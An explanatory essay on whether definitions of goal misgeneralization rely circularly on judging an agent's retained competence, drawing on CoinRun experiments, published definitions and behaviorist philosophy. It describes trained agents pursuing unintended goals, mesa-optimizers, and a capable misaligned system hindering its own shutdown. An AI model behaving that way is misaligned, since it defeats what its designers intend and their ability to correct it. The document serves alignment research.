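# Circularity in Defining Goal Misgeneralization by Retained Capabilities

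## Two ways a trained agent can fail in a new setting

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a trained machine-learning system meets a situation unlike those it learned from and still acts skillfully, but toward a goal its designers did not intend. AI safety researchers named this failure around 2022, mainly to distinguish it from a more familiar one, in which a system meets something new and stops doing anything sensible. To tell the two apart, one has to judge whether the system has kept its skills. But skill is always skill at something, so the usual definitions look circular.

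Most of the known examples come from reinforcement learning, in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent observes its surroundings and takes actions, and a number called the reward scores the results. The agent's policy is the rule that maps observations to actions, and today it is usually a neural network. Training adjusts the network over millions of steps so that actions that led to reward become more likely. The designers choose a reward that scores what they want done, which is called the intended goal. But the trained policy need not contain any statement of that goal. Training keeps whatever habits led to reward, and more than one set of habits may have done so.

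A distribution shift is a difference between the situations an agent was trained in and those it meets later, in testing or in use. Designers can rarely rule one out, since training cannot feasibly cover everything an agent will face in an open-ended environment (*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, 2025). Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) give a hypothetical example in *Goal Misgeneralization*. An AI assistant learns to arrange Alice's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, when she usually meets her friends in restaurants. When the pandemic begins, the assistant keeps booking tables, although Alice would now prefer a video call. During training, booking a restaurant and booking what Alice prefers had required the same actions.

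### The coin at the end of the level

The standard laboratory example is CoinRun, a simple video game. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues at OpenAI built it to measure how well agents handle levels they have not seen (*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, 2018). A character starts at the far left of a level and a single coin lies at the far right, with obstacles in between. Only the coin brings reward. The level ends when the character reaches the coin, dies by touching an obstacle, or has used 1,000 time steps. A program generates the levels, so the supply is practically endless.

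In the first results, agents failed because they lacked the ability to play new levels. Agents trained on fewer than 4,000 levels did much worse on new levels than on their training levels, and the gap was still noticeable at 16,000. They had not seen enough variety to learn the game. Distribution shift does not explain the gap, because the same generator produced both sets of levels.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used a later version of the game. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes this version as having stationary saws, enemies that pace back and forth, and chasms. They trained their agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps, with a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and 0 for everything else. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a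 wall. The agent learned to play these levels well. They then tested it on levels where the coin was at a random reachable spot. The agent still got through the obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

The reward was correct, since the agent received it only for getting the coin. But in every training level, the agent got the coin exactly when it reached the right-hand end, so the reward did not distinguish between the two goals. Langosco and colleagues say the agent learned to move right. They call this its behavioral objective, meaning the goal an agent appears to pursue, judging by its behavior.

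The agent does collect some coins in the test levels, because a randomly placed coin may lie on its route. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* and found that the standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A crude policy that only moves or jumps to the right, choosing among these moves at random, got it in 55.50%. Armstrong and colleagues think the small difference may come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. One of their screenshots shows the failure more clearly. The agent is at the right-hand wall, where it jumps up and down indefinitely with the coin in plain view behind it. Their paper was written to present a proprietary algorithm as the cure, which is a reason for some caution, but its results for the standard agent agree with the original experiment. Langosco and colleagues had compared their agent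 with a policy that can't see the coin. Their agent missed the coin less often than such a policy would, so the coin may have attracted it slightly.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the risks of general-purpose AI, still uses this case to explain goal misgeneralization.

An agent can also fail because it has lost its abilities. Langosco and colleagues count a failure of capability when the agent dies or gets stuck, so that it reaches neither the coin nor the end of the level. In an example from their conference slides that doesn't involve the coin, changing the contrast of the images the agent receives is enough to make it fail. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) call this kind of failure capability misgeneralization in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*.

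Shah and colleagues describe a single agent that fails in both ways. It moves around a three-dimensional world full of obstacles, earning reward for visiting colored spheres in the right order and losing reward for visiting them in the wrong one. During training, a partner controlled by a fixed program often shows the right order, and the agent learns to follow it. When the experimenters turn the agent's view upside down, it gets stuck near the top of the map and does nothing coherent. When they instead replace the partner with an "anti-expert" that visits the spheres in a wrong order, the agent navigates as well as before but follows the anti-expert and keeps incurring penalties, even though it observes its past reward.

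Agents can behave consistently in situations their training never contained, unlike in the upside-down case, even though training doesn't constrain what they do there. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on 108 agents in small mazes. Each agent had learned to reach an object of a certain color and shape, and most had then trained on a second object. Brown and Young put the agents in mazes with two objects, in 276 different pairings, and recorded which object each agent reached first. They used some of these choices to calculate a score for every object, then used the scores to predict the rest. The predictions picked the more frequently chosen object 89.73% of the time, and haphazard choices would not be this predictable. The test measured how consistent the choices were, not how efficiently the agents walked to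 the objects.

### Belief, goal and competence

People who say that an agent is capably pursuing the wrong thing are explaining its behavior the way they explain each other's, by what it takes to be true (belief), what it is trying to bring about (goal), and how good it is at bringing that about (competence). Ascribing any of these to an agent to make sense of its behavior is called attribution, and it implies nothing about whether the agent has an inner life. Shah and colleagues say explicitly that a system can have a goal in their sense without representing it internally or desiring anything.

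People often trade these attributions off against one another. When a man locks himself out of his house, his own actions have put him on the doorstep, but nobody concludes that he wanted to be there. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) uses this example, and that of losing a chess game, to criticize models of goal inference that treat people as nearly optimal at getting what they want. Such models leave no room for mistakes, so they can't account for how the man ended up on the doorstep.

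The agent's run past the coin can also be explained in several ways. The agent may be after the right-hand end of the level, as Langosco and colleagues propose. It may be after the coin but believe, in whatever sense a network can have beliefs, that the coin is where it always was. Or it may be after the coin but unable to pick it out against an unfamiliar background, which would be a gap in competence. Langosco and colleagues come close to this last explanation themselves when they introduce the example, writing that an agent might not recognize the coin in a new position and so navigate competently to the wrong place.

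### Why researchers keep the two failures apart

The score in CoinRun does not distinguish between these two kinds of failure. An agent that falls into a chasm and an agent that runs expertly past the coin to the far wall both get no reward. Anyone who cares only about the reward could simply classify both as failures to generalize.

The world of the colored spheres has penalties, so the two failures produce different scores. An agent that does nothing or moves at random usually ends with a reward of 0 or 1, while the agent that follows the anti-expert ends far below zero because it is good at following. Langosco and colleagues warn more generally that incompetence can cause accidents, whereas an agent with its abilities intact can use them to bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes. Some years earlier, Mikulik (2019), in *2-D Robustness*, had proposed dividing robustness, the degree to which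 a system keeps working in new conditions, into two quantities, one for capabilities and one for the match between the system's objective and the designers'. Engineers usually treat robustness as a single quantity of which more is better. On Mikulik's account, it can be preferable for a system to become thoroughly confused in a new situation, since a capable system with the wrong objective might, for example, hinder attempts to shut it down. He also admitted that there was no obvious way to tie the two quantities to anything measurable.

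The failures may also call for different repairs. Ngo and colleagues consider an agent that plans its actions using two learned components. A transition model predicts what situation will follow from an action, and a reward model predicts how much reward a situation will bring. The agent uses the transition model to predict where possible courses of action lead, then takes the one the reward model rates highest. If the agent does badly because its transition model is poor, a better transition model should help. But if the reward model is systematically wrong, an engineer who misdiagnoses the failure and improves the transition model can make matters worse, because the agent then plans more competently toward the wrong outcome.

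That argument is about an idealized design, and the CoinRun agent does not plan in this way, but the CoinRun experiments support a milder version of it. Training on more levels fixed the 2018 agents that could not play. But training on 100,000 levels did not make the 2022 agent go for the coin, because the coin was in the same place in every level. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much better at going to the coin in the test.

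The distinction also matters for forecasts. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) ask whether language models fail because they consistently pursue a wrong goal or because they are incoherent. They ran models on the same task many times and split the error into bias, which stays the same across attempts, and variance, which changes. In the 2025 models they tested, variance made up a larger share of the error when reasoning was longer. They expect failures on hard tasks to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a misaligned goal, and they draw conclusions from this about which safety research deserves priority. Their split does not quite match the one between goal and capability misgeneralization, because a model that makes the same arithmetic mistake every time has a bias but need not have a wrong goal.

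These reasons for keeping the failures apart help only someone who can tell which failure has happened. Even young children can do something similar with people. Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2016), in *The Naïve Utility Calculus*, report an experiment in which five-year-olds watched two puppets choose between cookies on a low box and crackers on a high one. One puppet liked crackers better and the other liked both equally, but both took the cookies. When the experimenters asked which puppet could not climb, the children picked the one that preferred crackers. Neither puppet had tried to climb, but that one had a reason to.

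The children knew what each puppet liked, but an observer of a trained network doesn't know what the agent's goal is. In the screenshot from Armstrong and colleagues, the agent jumping at the right-hand wall is stuck if its goal is the coin, but has succeeded if its goal is to reach the end of the level. It is therefore unclear how anyone can tell that an agent is still competent before knowing its goal.

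## How the published definitions rely on competence

The main published definitions of goal misgeneralization all depend on competence, but in different ways. Some start from the agent's goal and judge its competence by that goal, while one counts what the agent does well as its goal.

### Perfect inverse reinforcement learning

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, imagine an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It is then placed in new mazes where the doors are blue and some other objects are red. The agent might still go to the doors. But if it reliably goes to the red objects instead, its capabilities have carried over to the new mazes while its objective has not.

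Hubinger and colleagues were mainly concerned with what they call mesa-optimizers, which are trained systems that search through possible plans or outputs for the ones that score best by some criterion stored inside the system, the mesa-objective. Many trained systems may do no such search, so for the general case the paper uses the behavioral objective, a term that Langosco and colleagues also apply to the CoinRun agent. Hubinger and colleagues identify it with the objective that "perfect inverse reinforcement learning" would recover. Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring the reward function an agent is pursuing from its observed behavior.

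In a version posted on a forum, the authors introduced this definition with the words "more formally". A commenter replied that it was very far from formal. The commenter asked whether perfect inference would assume that the agent is perfectly optimal or allow for biases, how it would determine which actions were open to the agent, and how it would choose between reward functions that fit the training data equally well. One of the authors agreed completely and said they had not meant to write "more formally". The phrase does not appear in the paper.

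The question about optimality became more pressing in 2020, when Hubinger defined competence in terms of the behavioral objective. *Re-Define Intent Alignment?*, a forum post that proposes changes to Hubinger's terms, restates the definition: an agent is "capability robust" if it performs well on its behavioral objective even outside the training distribution.

If perfect inference assumes an optimal agent, it will return an objective for which the agent's actions were the best available, whatever they were, and no agent could fail to be capability robust. The agent with the upside-down view, stuck near the top of its map, would have the objective of staying there. Hubinger and colleagues recognize the extreme case, writing that even bricks and bottle caps arguably have a behavioral objective. For a bottle cap, it might be a function that gives 1 if the cap does what it in fact does and 0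 otherwise. The cap is then trivially optimal in every situation, and they consider such an objective neither interesting nor useful.

If perfect inference allows for mistakes, inferring the behavioral objective requires deciding which of the agent's actions were mistakes and which expressed an unusual preference. That is a judgment about competence, which Hubinger's definition was supposed to provide. Capability robustness depends on the behavioral objective, which in turn depends on an assumption about how competent the agent is.

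*Re-Define Intent Alignment?* proposes measuring robustness against the mesa-objective instead. A commenter on the post explains why this might help. Suppose an agent's behavior so far is consistent with three objectives, X, Y and Z. An experimenter tests how well it does at X in a new situation, and it does badly. The agent may have lost some ability, or it may never have cared about X. If the experimenter knew that the mesa-objective was Y, then a bad result at Y would count against the agent's capability.

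The mesa-objective is internal to the system, so it does not depend on an observer's view of how well the system behaves. The post acknowledges the drawback that the new concept applies only to systems that have a mesa-objective. Another commenter did not expect such systems to appear in practice, and added that if acting intentionally requires a mesa-objective, humans cannot do it. Langosco and colleagues say that their experiments do not demonstrate mesa-optimization, so the proposal cannot be applied to the CoinRun agent until someone finds an objective inside it.

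### Acting capably toward another reward

Langosco and colleagues say goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent trained on one reward gets low reward in a changed environment because it "continues to act capably yet appears to optimize a different reward". Anyone with the intended reward function can check whether the reward is low. The rest is harder to check, because the definition gives no standard for acting capably apart from the different reward the agent appears to optimize. The probabilistic version of the definition combines these two conditions into a single test of whether the behavior looks more like the pursuit of some reward than like the output of an undirected policy.

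In their introduction, they write that capabilities roughly correspond to understanding the environment's dynamics and goals to understanding the reward function, which would separate competence from goals. The dynamics are the environment's rules, such as how far a jump carries the character or what happens when it touches a saw. An agent could understand these rules whatever its goal. A direct measure of that understanding would give a standard of competence that did not mention a goal, but the definition does not use one. It is also hard to infer understanding from behavior, since an agent that never jumps may not know what jumping does or may have no reason to jump.

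In the CoinRun experiments, Langosco and colleagues counted a case as goal misgeneralization when the agent missed the coin and reached the end of the level. They measured capability failures on the training levels, where the coin was usually at the end. On the test levels, then, reaching the end was the evidence both that the agent had kept its skills and that it was pursuing the end of the level, or something close to it.

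That is a reasonable reading of CoinRun, where the agent has to get past many obstacles to reach the far wall. The same paper's Keys and Chests experiment is less clear-cut. The agent moves through a maze collecting keys, which it uses to open chests, and it is rewarded only for opening chests. Training had twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth collecting. In the test, there were twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Langosco and colleagues describe its objective as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests.

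Occasionally, the agent was distracted by the pictures of keys in the top right corner of the screen, which only show the keys it is already carrying, and spent the rest of the episode trying to collect them. This is a mistake if the agent's goal is to gather keys, but if its goal is to reach anything that looks like a key, it is doing what it can. Requiring that the agent "act capably" does not settle which goal it has, because what counts as capable depends on the goal. Langosco and colleagues accept that objectives other than the ones they propose may explain their agents' behavior, but they say it is enough for their purposes that a plausible one exists.

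### Capable of the intended goal

Shah and colleagues' definition applies to any learning system, including language models. It requires three things in the test setting: the model has the capabilities needed to achieve the intended goal, its behavior is not consistent with that goal, and its behavior is consistent with some other goal.

Shah and colleagues' definition depends on what it means for behavior to be consistent with a goal. They say that a model's behavior is consistent with the goal of performing a task if the model performs the task well without further tuning. They use "capability" more broadly, for what a model could be quickly tuned to do, and they call this provisional. A consistent goal is then a capability that the model displays without tuning. Their definition derives the goal from competence, which is the reverse of Hubinger's approach.

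Under this definition, an agent cannot be incompetent at a goal its behavior is consistent with. For example, a man who locks himself out of his house is not behaving consistently with the goal of being indoors, even if he wants to be inside. Shah and colleagues could accept this because they are not trying to describe desires. They also accept that a model's behavior in one setting may be consistent with several goals.

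The paper's examples had to meet three conditions. The model must behave well in training and then badly in a new setting, without any further training there. It must have clear capabilities that it "visibly retains". And it must be possible to attribute a goal to the model, meaning some non-trivial task on which it achieves a near-optimal score. Without the word "non-trivial", even a bottle cap would have a goal, because it scores perfectly on the task of behaving like a bottle cap. But the paper gives no test for which tasks are trivial.

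For each example, Shah and colleagues list the unintended goal and the retained capabilities, and in some examples the two are nearly the same. One agent earns reward by cutting down trees, which grow back more slowly when fewer are left. Its unintended goal is to chop trees as fast as possible, and its listed capability is chopping trees at a given speed. The agent that visits colored spheres has the unintended goal of imitating a demonstration, and one of its listed capabilities is imitating another agent. Its other listed capability, traversing the environment, is better evidence because the agent would also need it for the intended goal.

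An example with Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model, shows how much the choice of goal matters. The experimenters gave the model ten sample dialogues in which a computer asks the user for the values of exactly two unknowns, then evaluates an expression such as x + y − 3. The model then correctly handled expressions with one or three unknowns. Given 6 + 2, however, it asked the user "What's 6?", and when the user replied with 6, it answered 8.

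If the task is to evaluate expressions with as few questions as possible, asking an unnecessary question looks like confusion. Shah and colleagues instead attribute to the model the goal of asking at least one question before answering, and by that standard it does well. Their reading has some independent support here, because the model got the right sum and so had not lost the arithmetic that the intended task requires.

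### An agent that does not recognize the coin

Shah and colleagues point out that their definition, unlike the one in Langosco and colleagues, requires the model to be able to carry out the intended goal in the test environment. If the model cannot do this, they would call the case a failure of capability.

In their introduction, Langosco and colleagues imagine an agent that runs past the coin because it does not recognize the coin in a new place. By their definition, this is a clear instance of goal misgeneralization, because the reward is low, the agent still runs and jumps well, and it appears to pursue the end of the level. But an agent that can't recognize a moved coin lacks an ability it needs to collect one. By Shah and colleagues' definition, this is a failure of capability, at least if no quick tuning would restore that ability.

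Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization by what the agent does with the skills it still has. Shah and colleagues' definition also depends on what the agent could have done instead, which a recording of an agent running past a coin does not show.

Shah and colleagues nevertheless include CoinRun among their examples. They repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and averaged the results over ten training runs. Agents that had always found the coin at the end of the level usually ignored a coin placed in the middle. These agents earned almost the same reward when the coin was invisible, so Shah and colleagues infer that they had been collecting coins only by bumping into them, perhaps unlike the original agent.

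Making the coin invisible is a good test of whether the coin guides the agent, but it is less useful for finding out why it doesn't. An agent that recognizes the coin but does not pursue it would earn the same reward whether or not the coin was visible. So would an agent that can recognize a coin only when it is next to a wall. Only the first agent meets Shah and colleagues' definition.

They also report that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level collected coins placed anywhere. This shows that a network of that kind can learn to find coins in new places, but because those agents were trained differently, it doesn't show what the original agents could recognize. On the published evidence, CoinRun is goal misgeneralization by Langosco and colleagues' definition, but only possibly by Shah and colleagues'.

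### Definitions from 2025 and 2026

Some recent work repeats the early definition unchanged. For example, *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) separates goal misgeneralization from other failures on the grounds that the model "retains competence".

*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) deals with agents that propose explicit targets and then try to reach them. For these agents, goal misgeneralization would mean choosing invalid targets, and capability misgeneralization would mean pursuing targets badly. The two are hard to separate even though the targets can be inspected, because evaluating a target requires the agent to understand whether and how it can reach it, which is itself a capability. Correcting the agent's false estimates of what it can reach therefore reduces both kinds of failure.

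*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* comes closest to escaping the problem, because it defines a kind of distribution shift rather than a kind of agent. The theorist fixes two reward functions in advance, a true goal and a proxy goal. In one of the paper's environments, a mouse in a maze has the true goal of reaching a piece of cheese and the proxy goal of reaching the top left corner. A level is "non-distinguishing" if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal, for example when the cheese is in that corner. A level is "distinguishing" if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls short of the best possible true return by more than a set amount, C. In the shift the paper studies, distinguishing levels make up a small share α of training and a larger share β of deployment.

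Applying this definition does not require judging a trained agent's skill, because the policies it refers to are optimal for the proxy by stipulation. The paper then proves that ordinary training can produce goal misgeneralization under such a shift. The proof assumes that returns lie between 0 and 1 and that training may stop at any policy whose average return is within ε of the best. A policy that pursues the proxy everywhere loses nothing on the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average loss in training is at most α. If α is no larger than ε, training may stop at that policy. In deployment, the policy can be optimal for the proxy and still fall more than βC short on the true goal.

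The proposed remedy is to train against an adversary that picks the levels where the policy has the most regret. Regret is the gap between the best possible return on a level and the return the policy gets. In the paper's basic setting, the policy can observe which level it is in, so some policy has zero regret everywhere. A policy that comes within ε of the smallest possible worst-case regret therefore has regret of at most ε on any mixture of levels, including the one in deployment. This guarantee doesn't require anyone to distinguish the two failures, because a policy with little regret on the true goal is neither incompetent nor sacrificing the true goal to pursue another.

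The researchers also needed this distinction to diagnose failures in their trained agents. Their main measure was the return for the true goal on 256 distinguishing levels, but a mouse that could no longer get through a maze would also score badly on that. They therefore checked that agents trained with the standard method still did well on non-distinguishing levels and earned a high return for the proxy goal on distinguishing ones. From these results, they could conclude that standard training led to goal misgeneralization in the cheese maze until roughly 10% of the training levels were distinguishing. This diagnosis requires knowing the proxy beforehand, although their own training method does not. The researchers knew it because they had built it into the levels.

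The most recent definition comes from Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a paper about training AI systems to report what they believe. They call an agent robustly capable with respect to a utility function, which represents a goal, if its policy is optimal for that function under every distribution in a given set. An agent's goal misgeneralizes if the agent is robustly capable with respect to the training objective in training, but on new distributions does very badly on that objective while being robustly capable with respect to another utility function. Elsewhere, the paper uses a looser standard that requires only that the agent's regret stay below a bound, but regret is also a shortfall measured against a stated utility function.

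This makes the dependence explicit but does not remove it. The definition as written also sets no limit on the other utility function. If an agent gets stuck in a single new environment, one can write a utility function that rewards exactly the actions it takes, as with the bottle cap, and the agent then counts as robustly capable. Friedl and colleagues' definition has no counterpart to the word "non-trivial" in Shah and colleagues' conditions.

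One of their own examples has the same ambiguity as the unrecognized coin. An agent learns to judge whether code is correct, using labels from a human engineer who makes no mistakes on the training examples. Giving the correct label and giving the label the engineer would give are equally good policies in training, but they differ on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice. An agent that passes such code as correct predicts the engineer's labels very well, so by the definition its goal has misgeneralized. But an agent that aimed at the truth and had the engineer's blind spots would give the same labels, and the definition would classify it the same way.

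Friedl and colleagues can represent such blind spots because they separate the environment from the agent's model of it. In one example, a football referee wrongly disallows a goal because he falsely believes his linesmen have taken bribes. They treat the call as honest and trace the error to his inaccurate model of the situation, which they count as a lack of capability. But in their definition of goal misgeneralization, they judge policies only by performance in the true environment.

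They also rely on an earlier theorem by two of the paper's authors, Jon Richens and Tom Everitt. According to the theorem, an agent that is robustly capable in an environment must, under certain conditions, have learned how that environment works. Friedl and colleagues point out that the theorem assumes the agent's utility function is already given, so it may give less support than it seems to for the idea that capability is an understanding of the dynamics.

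## Why competence presupposes a goal

Anyone who applies these definitions by watching what an agent does runs into the same argument. It has four premises:

1. An agent's goal has misgeneralized only if the agent stays competent in the new setting while pursuing a goal its designers did not intend.
2. Competence is always competence at some goal. To judge it, an observer has to state a goal and compare what the agent achieved with the best it could have achieved by that standard.
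3. The intended goal cannot be the standard, because the agent does badly by it. The observer has to use the goal the agent actually has.
4. An observer who has only the agent's behavior to go on identifies its goal by looking for one that the behavior serves well.

The observer therefore needs to know the agent's goal to judge its competence, and has to assume some competence to infer the goal. In CoinRun, the agent's reaching the far wall had to serve as evidence of both.

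Premise 3 needs a qualification, because Shah and colleagues also require that the agent could have achieved the intended goal. But we cannot tell from the agent's behavior in the test whether it could have.

Premises 2 and 4 are easier to resist. Premise 2 would be false if observers could measure skill directly, as an understanding of the environment's rules. Premise 4 does not apply to an observer who can look up the goal. Shah and colleagues describe a toy case of this kind, an assistant that books flights for a user named Alice. It scores each flight by a weighted sum of its price, its number of stops and whether it flies at night, then books the flight with the highest score. Alice mainly wants to avoid stops, but she also prefers cheap flights and dislikes flying at night. In the two choices the assistant learns from, she took the only nonstop flight, although it flew at night and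 a cheaper one was available. The assistant ends up with weights that favor expensive night flights, and later books the worst flight on the list for her. An observer can tell that the assistant has the wrong goal and is not confused, because its goal consists of three weights that anyone can read and it always picks the flight that scores highest by them.

A trained neural network has no such list of weights on display, so for most of the published examples premise 4 stands.

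### A corridor with five cells

The problem arises even in a small example. A corridor has five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. The agent starts in cell 3 and has two moves, each one cell left or right. The coin was always in cell 5 during training, but now it is in cell 1. The agent moves right twice and ends in cell 5.

Let competence be the return the agent obtained divided by the best return it could have obtained, where the return is the total reward for the episode. Each candidate goal pays 1 if the agent achieves it and 0 if it does not. Four readings of the agent's walk then get these scores:

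| Reading | Return obtained | Best attainable return | Competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| It wants to be in cell 5 and sees the situation truly | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| It wants the coin but believes the coin is in cell 5 | 1 by its beliefs, 0 in fact | 1 | 1 by its beliefs, 0 in fact |
| It wants the coin, has true beliefs and steers badly | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| It wants to avoid the coin and sees the situation truly | 1 | 1 | 1 |

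The agent makes the same two moves in every row. This is goal misgeneralization if its goal is to reach cell 5, and capability misgeneralization if its goal is to get the coin but it steers badly. Bad steering is plausible even in such a simple task, because an agent that always started in cell 3 during training never had a reason to move left and may not have learned how.

The agent with the false belief fits neither label well. It has the goal its designers intended, and its actions would have achieved that goal if the coin had been where it believed. A commenter on Hubinger's 2020 definitions raised the similar case of a well-meaning AI researcher who unwittingly builds a dangerous system, and could not say in what sense the researcher lacked capability. Both the researcher and the agent are incompetent if competence means actually succeeding, but not if it means acting sensibly on one's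 beliefs. An interpreter who follows interpretive charity, and so assumes that agents have mostly true beliefs, would set aside the false-belief reading from the start.

The agent's behavior in training is also evidence against the last row. An agent that wanted to avoid the coin would have walked away from cell 5 in training, when the coin was there, but this one walked toward it. The evidence therefore does reduce the number of possible goals, although an interpreter could still reply that the agent avoids coins only when they are in cell 1.

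### Empty, underdetermined or trivial

People who complain that the definition is circular may have any of three charges in mind, and the charges need different answers.

In the corridor, the definition has some content once someone has said which goals count, because it sorts behavior even though it explains goals by competence and competence by goals. It is therefore not empty, which may be what people mean when they call it circular. Suppose the only candidate goals are reaching the coin and reaching cell 5, and the agent sees the corridor as it is. If it moves right and then left, it finishes in cell 3, where it started, and scores 0 on both. The definition classifies this agent as incompetent, but classifies the agent that walked to cell 5 differently.

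Another objection is that the evidence does not settle which reading is right. Langosco and colleagues use a distinction that Amin and Singh drew in 2016 for inverse reinforcement learning. Some reward functions are indistinguishable because they differ only in how they are written. Doubling every reward, for example, doesn't change what an agent should do. Others are indistinguishable only in the situations observed so far, and would require different behavior elsewhere. In the training corridor, wanting the coin and wanting cell 5 were indistinguishable in this second way. Moving the coin separated them, but it left open whether a coin-seeking agent had made a mistake. The observer doesn't know enough yet, as is common in science, but that is no reason to think there is nothing to know.

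The last complaint is that, mathematically, every policy is optimal for some reward. The simplest proof is a constant reward. If the agent gets 1 whatever it does, no policy can do better than any other, so its competence is always 1. The corridor allows four sequences of two moves. Only one ends in cell 5 and three avoid the coin, but all four are optimal for the constant reward. A perfect score therefore means less when more sequences would have earned it.

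One could try to exclude the constant reward by changing the formula. The current ratio is awkward anyway, because if getting the coin pays 2 and missing it pays 1, the agent that steers badly scores one half instead of 0, although the goal is the same. The usual repair is to divide the agent's gain over the worst attainable return by the gap between the best and worst returns. A constant reward then yields 0 divided by 0, which is undefined. But the new formula does not exclude a reward that pays 1 for moving right twice and 0 for anything else, which is the bottle cap's objective.

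Further observation does not rule out rewards constructed to fit the agent's behavior, because the interpreter can extend them to fit whatever the agent does next. A general preference for simple explanations does not solve the problem either, since Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behavior and simplicity together do not determine an agent's reward. It helps to restrict the goal class, the set of candidate goals, before looking at the behavior, as Shah and colleagues do informally when they ask for a "non-trivial" task.

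The three charges are only loosely connected. If every reward function is a candidate, every agent is competent at something, so capability misgeneralization never occurs and the charge of emptiness is correct. Restricting the class of candidates gives the definition content again, but the evidence may still fit more than one account of the agent. The first three rows of the table use only two goals, the coin and cell 5, and all three rows fit what the agent did.

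### The same circle in the philosophy of mind

Philosophers had a similar argument about people in the 1950s, over philosophical behaviorism, the view that having a belief or a desire means being disposed to behave in certain ways. On a simple version, a woman believes that it is raining if she is disposed to say so when asked. But she may not want to say so, so the definition of belief has to mention desire, which the behaviorist also has to define in terms of behavior. Schlosser, in *Why Behaviorism and Anti-Representationalism Are Untenable* (2020), reports that philosophers commonly regard this circularity as the most devastating problem for the view.

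Schlosser traces the objection to Chisholm's *Perceiving* (1957), among others. Chisholm examined a definition of expectation that he thought was the behaviorist's best hope. On this definition, Jones expects to meet his aunt at the railroad station if he is in a bodily state that meeting her there would satisfy and failing to meet her would disrupt. But Jones may meet his aunt and take her for someone else. He may be at the railroad station but believe he is at the bus terminal, so that meeting her there would surprise him. Or he may not care enough to look for her. Each repair to the definition reintroduces what Jones perceives, believes or wants.

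A footnote in the same chapter bears more directly on competence. R. B. Braithwaite had suggested that a man believes something if he would act in a way that tends to satisfy his motives, provided the belief is true. Chisholm replied that people who have gone over Niagara Falls correctly believed the water at the bottom was deep and wanted to survive, yet going over the falls did not tend to keep them alive. A true belief and a definite goal do not determine what someone will do or how well it will turn out, so an observer also has to estimate a third factor.

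Peter Geach made much the same objection in *Mental Acts*, also published in 1957, arguing that what a man does when he believes it will rain depends on what he wants.

In *Aspects of Scientific Explanation and Other Essays in the Philosophy of Science* (1965), the philosopher Carl Hempel calls attributions of belief and of goals "epistemically interdependent". If Henry wants a drink of water, he will drink the liquid someone offers him only if he believes it is drinkable water. If he believes the streets are slushy, he will put on galoshes only if he wants dry feet. Henry's behavior can therefore test a belief and a goal only as a pair. Hempel thought we could still identify people's beliefs and goals, because we often know one of the two beforehand. If we have good reason to think that a man is trying to tell the truth, his answers are a good guide to his beliefs.

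Hempel also saw that the test for whether a man wants something assumes competence. We check whether he does what, by his own beliefs, gives him the best chance of getting it, which takes for granted that he acts rationally. If we treated every apparent lapse as a sign that we had misjudged his beliefs or goals, nobody could count as acting irrationally. Hempel's example is Otto von Bismarck, who in 1870 edited a telegram from the Prussian king before publishing it, to provoke France into war. Historians do not know every alternative Bismarck considered. If we inferred that he thought the others less promising just because he did not choose them, we would be adjusting his expectations to make his choice rational.

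Hempel answers that we can sometimes keep our account of a person's beliefs and goals and conclude that the person acted poorly in light of them. People overlook facts they know, forget part of what they want, or make mistakes in reasoning. We have grounds for concluding this when we know that they were tired, upset or short of time. Experimenters who turn an agent's visual input upside down similarly have a reason to expect incompetence before they see what the agent does, but those who only move a coin do not.

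### Defining the terms together

Terms that depend on one another can still be well defined. In *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970), Lewis gives a method for defining the terms of a new scientific theory, which often introduces several at once. He writes the theory as one long sentence and replaces each new term with a variable, leaving the terms people already understood in place. The new terms then name the things that together make the resulting formula true. In *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (1972), Lewis extended the method to common-sense psychology, which he regarded as a folk theory.

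Schlosser gives a simplified definition of pain that uses three internal states. Damage to the body tends to cause the first, which tends to cause wincing, moaning and the other two states. A person in pain is in the first state. The other two are the desire to relieve the pain and a belief about how to do it, but the definition doesn't use those terms. It specifies all three states by their causes and effects, so it doesn't use one mental term to explain another.

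Belief, goal and competence could be treated the same way. A theory might attribute to an agent one feature that represents how things are, another that ranks outcomes, and a third that governs how reliably the agent carries out the action the other two favor. This answers the charge of emptiness only under certain conditions, which matter for goal misgeneralization.

Lewis requires that exactly one set of things fits the theory. If nothing fits, its terms refer to nothing, as "phlogiston" does. Lewis argues that they also refer to nothing if several sets fit, since any choice among them would be arbitrary. This condition concerns what is true of the world, which may be more than an observer has found out, so the corridor agent may have a goal even though several rows of the table fit its observed behavior. If goals and beliefs are features inside the agent, perhaps only one row is true of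 it, and the observer has not discovered which. If having a goal is just behaving in a way that suits the goal, there is no further fact to discover. The rows in which the agent succeeds are then equally correct, and "the agent's goal" refers to nothing.

Shah and colleagues take the purely behavioral view of goals. Their definition doesn't require a unique goal, because any goal other than the intended one will do. But it therefore relies more on the word "non-trivial".

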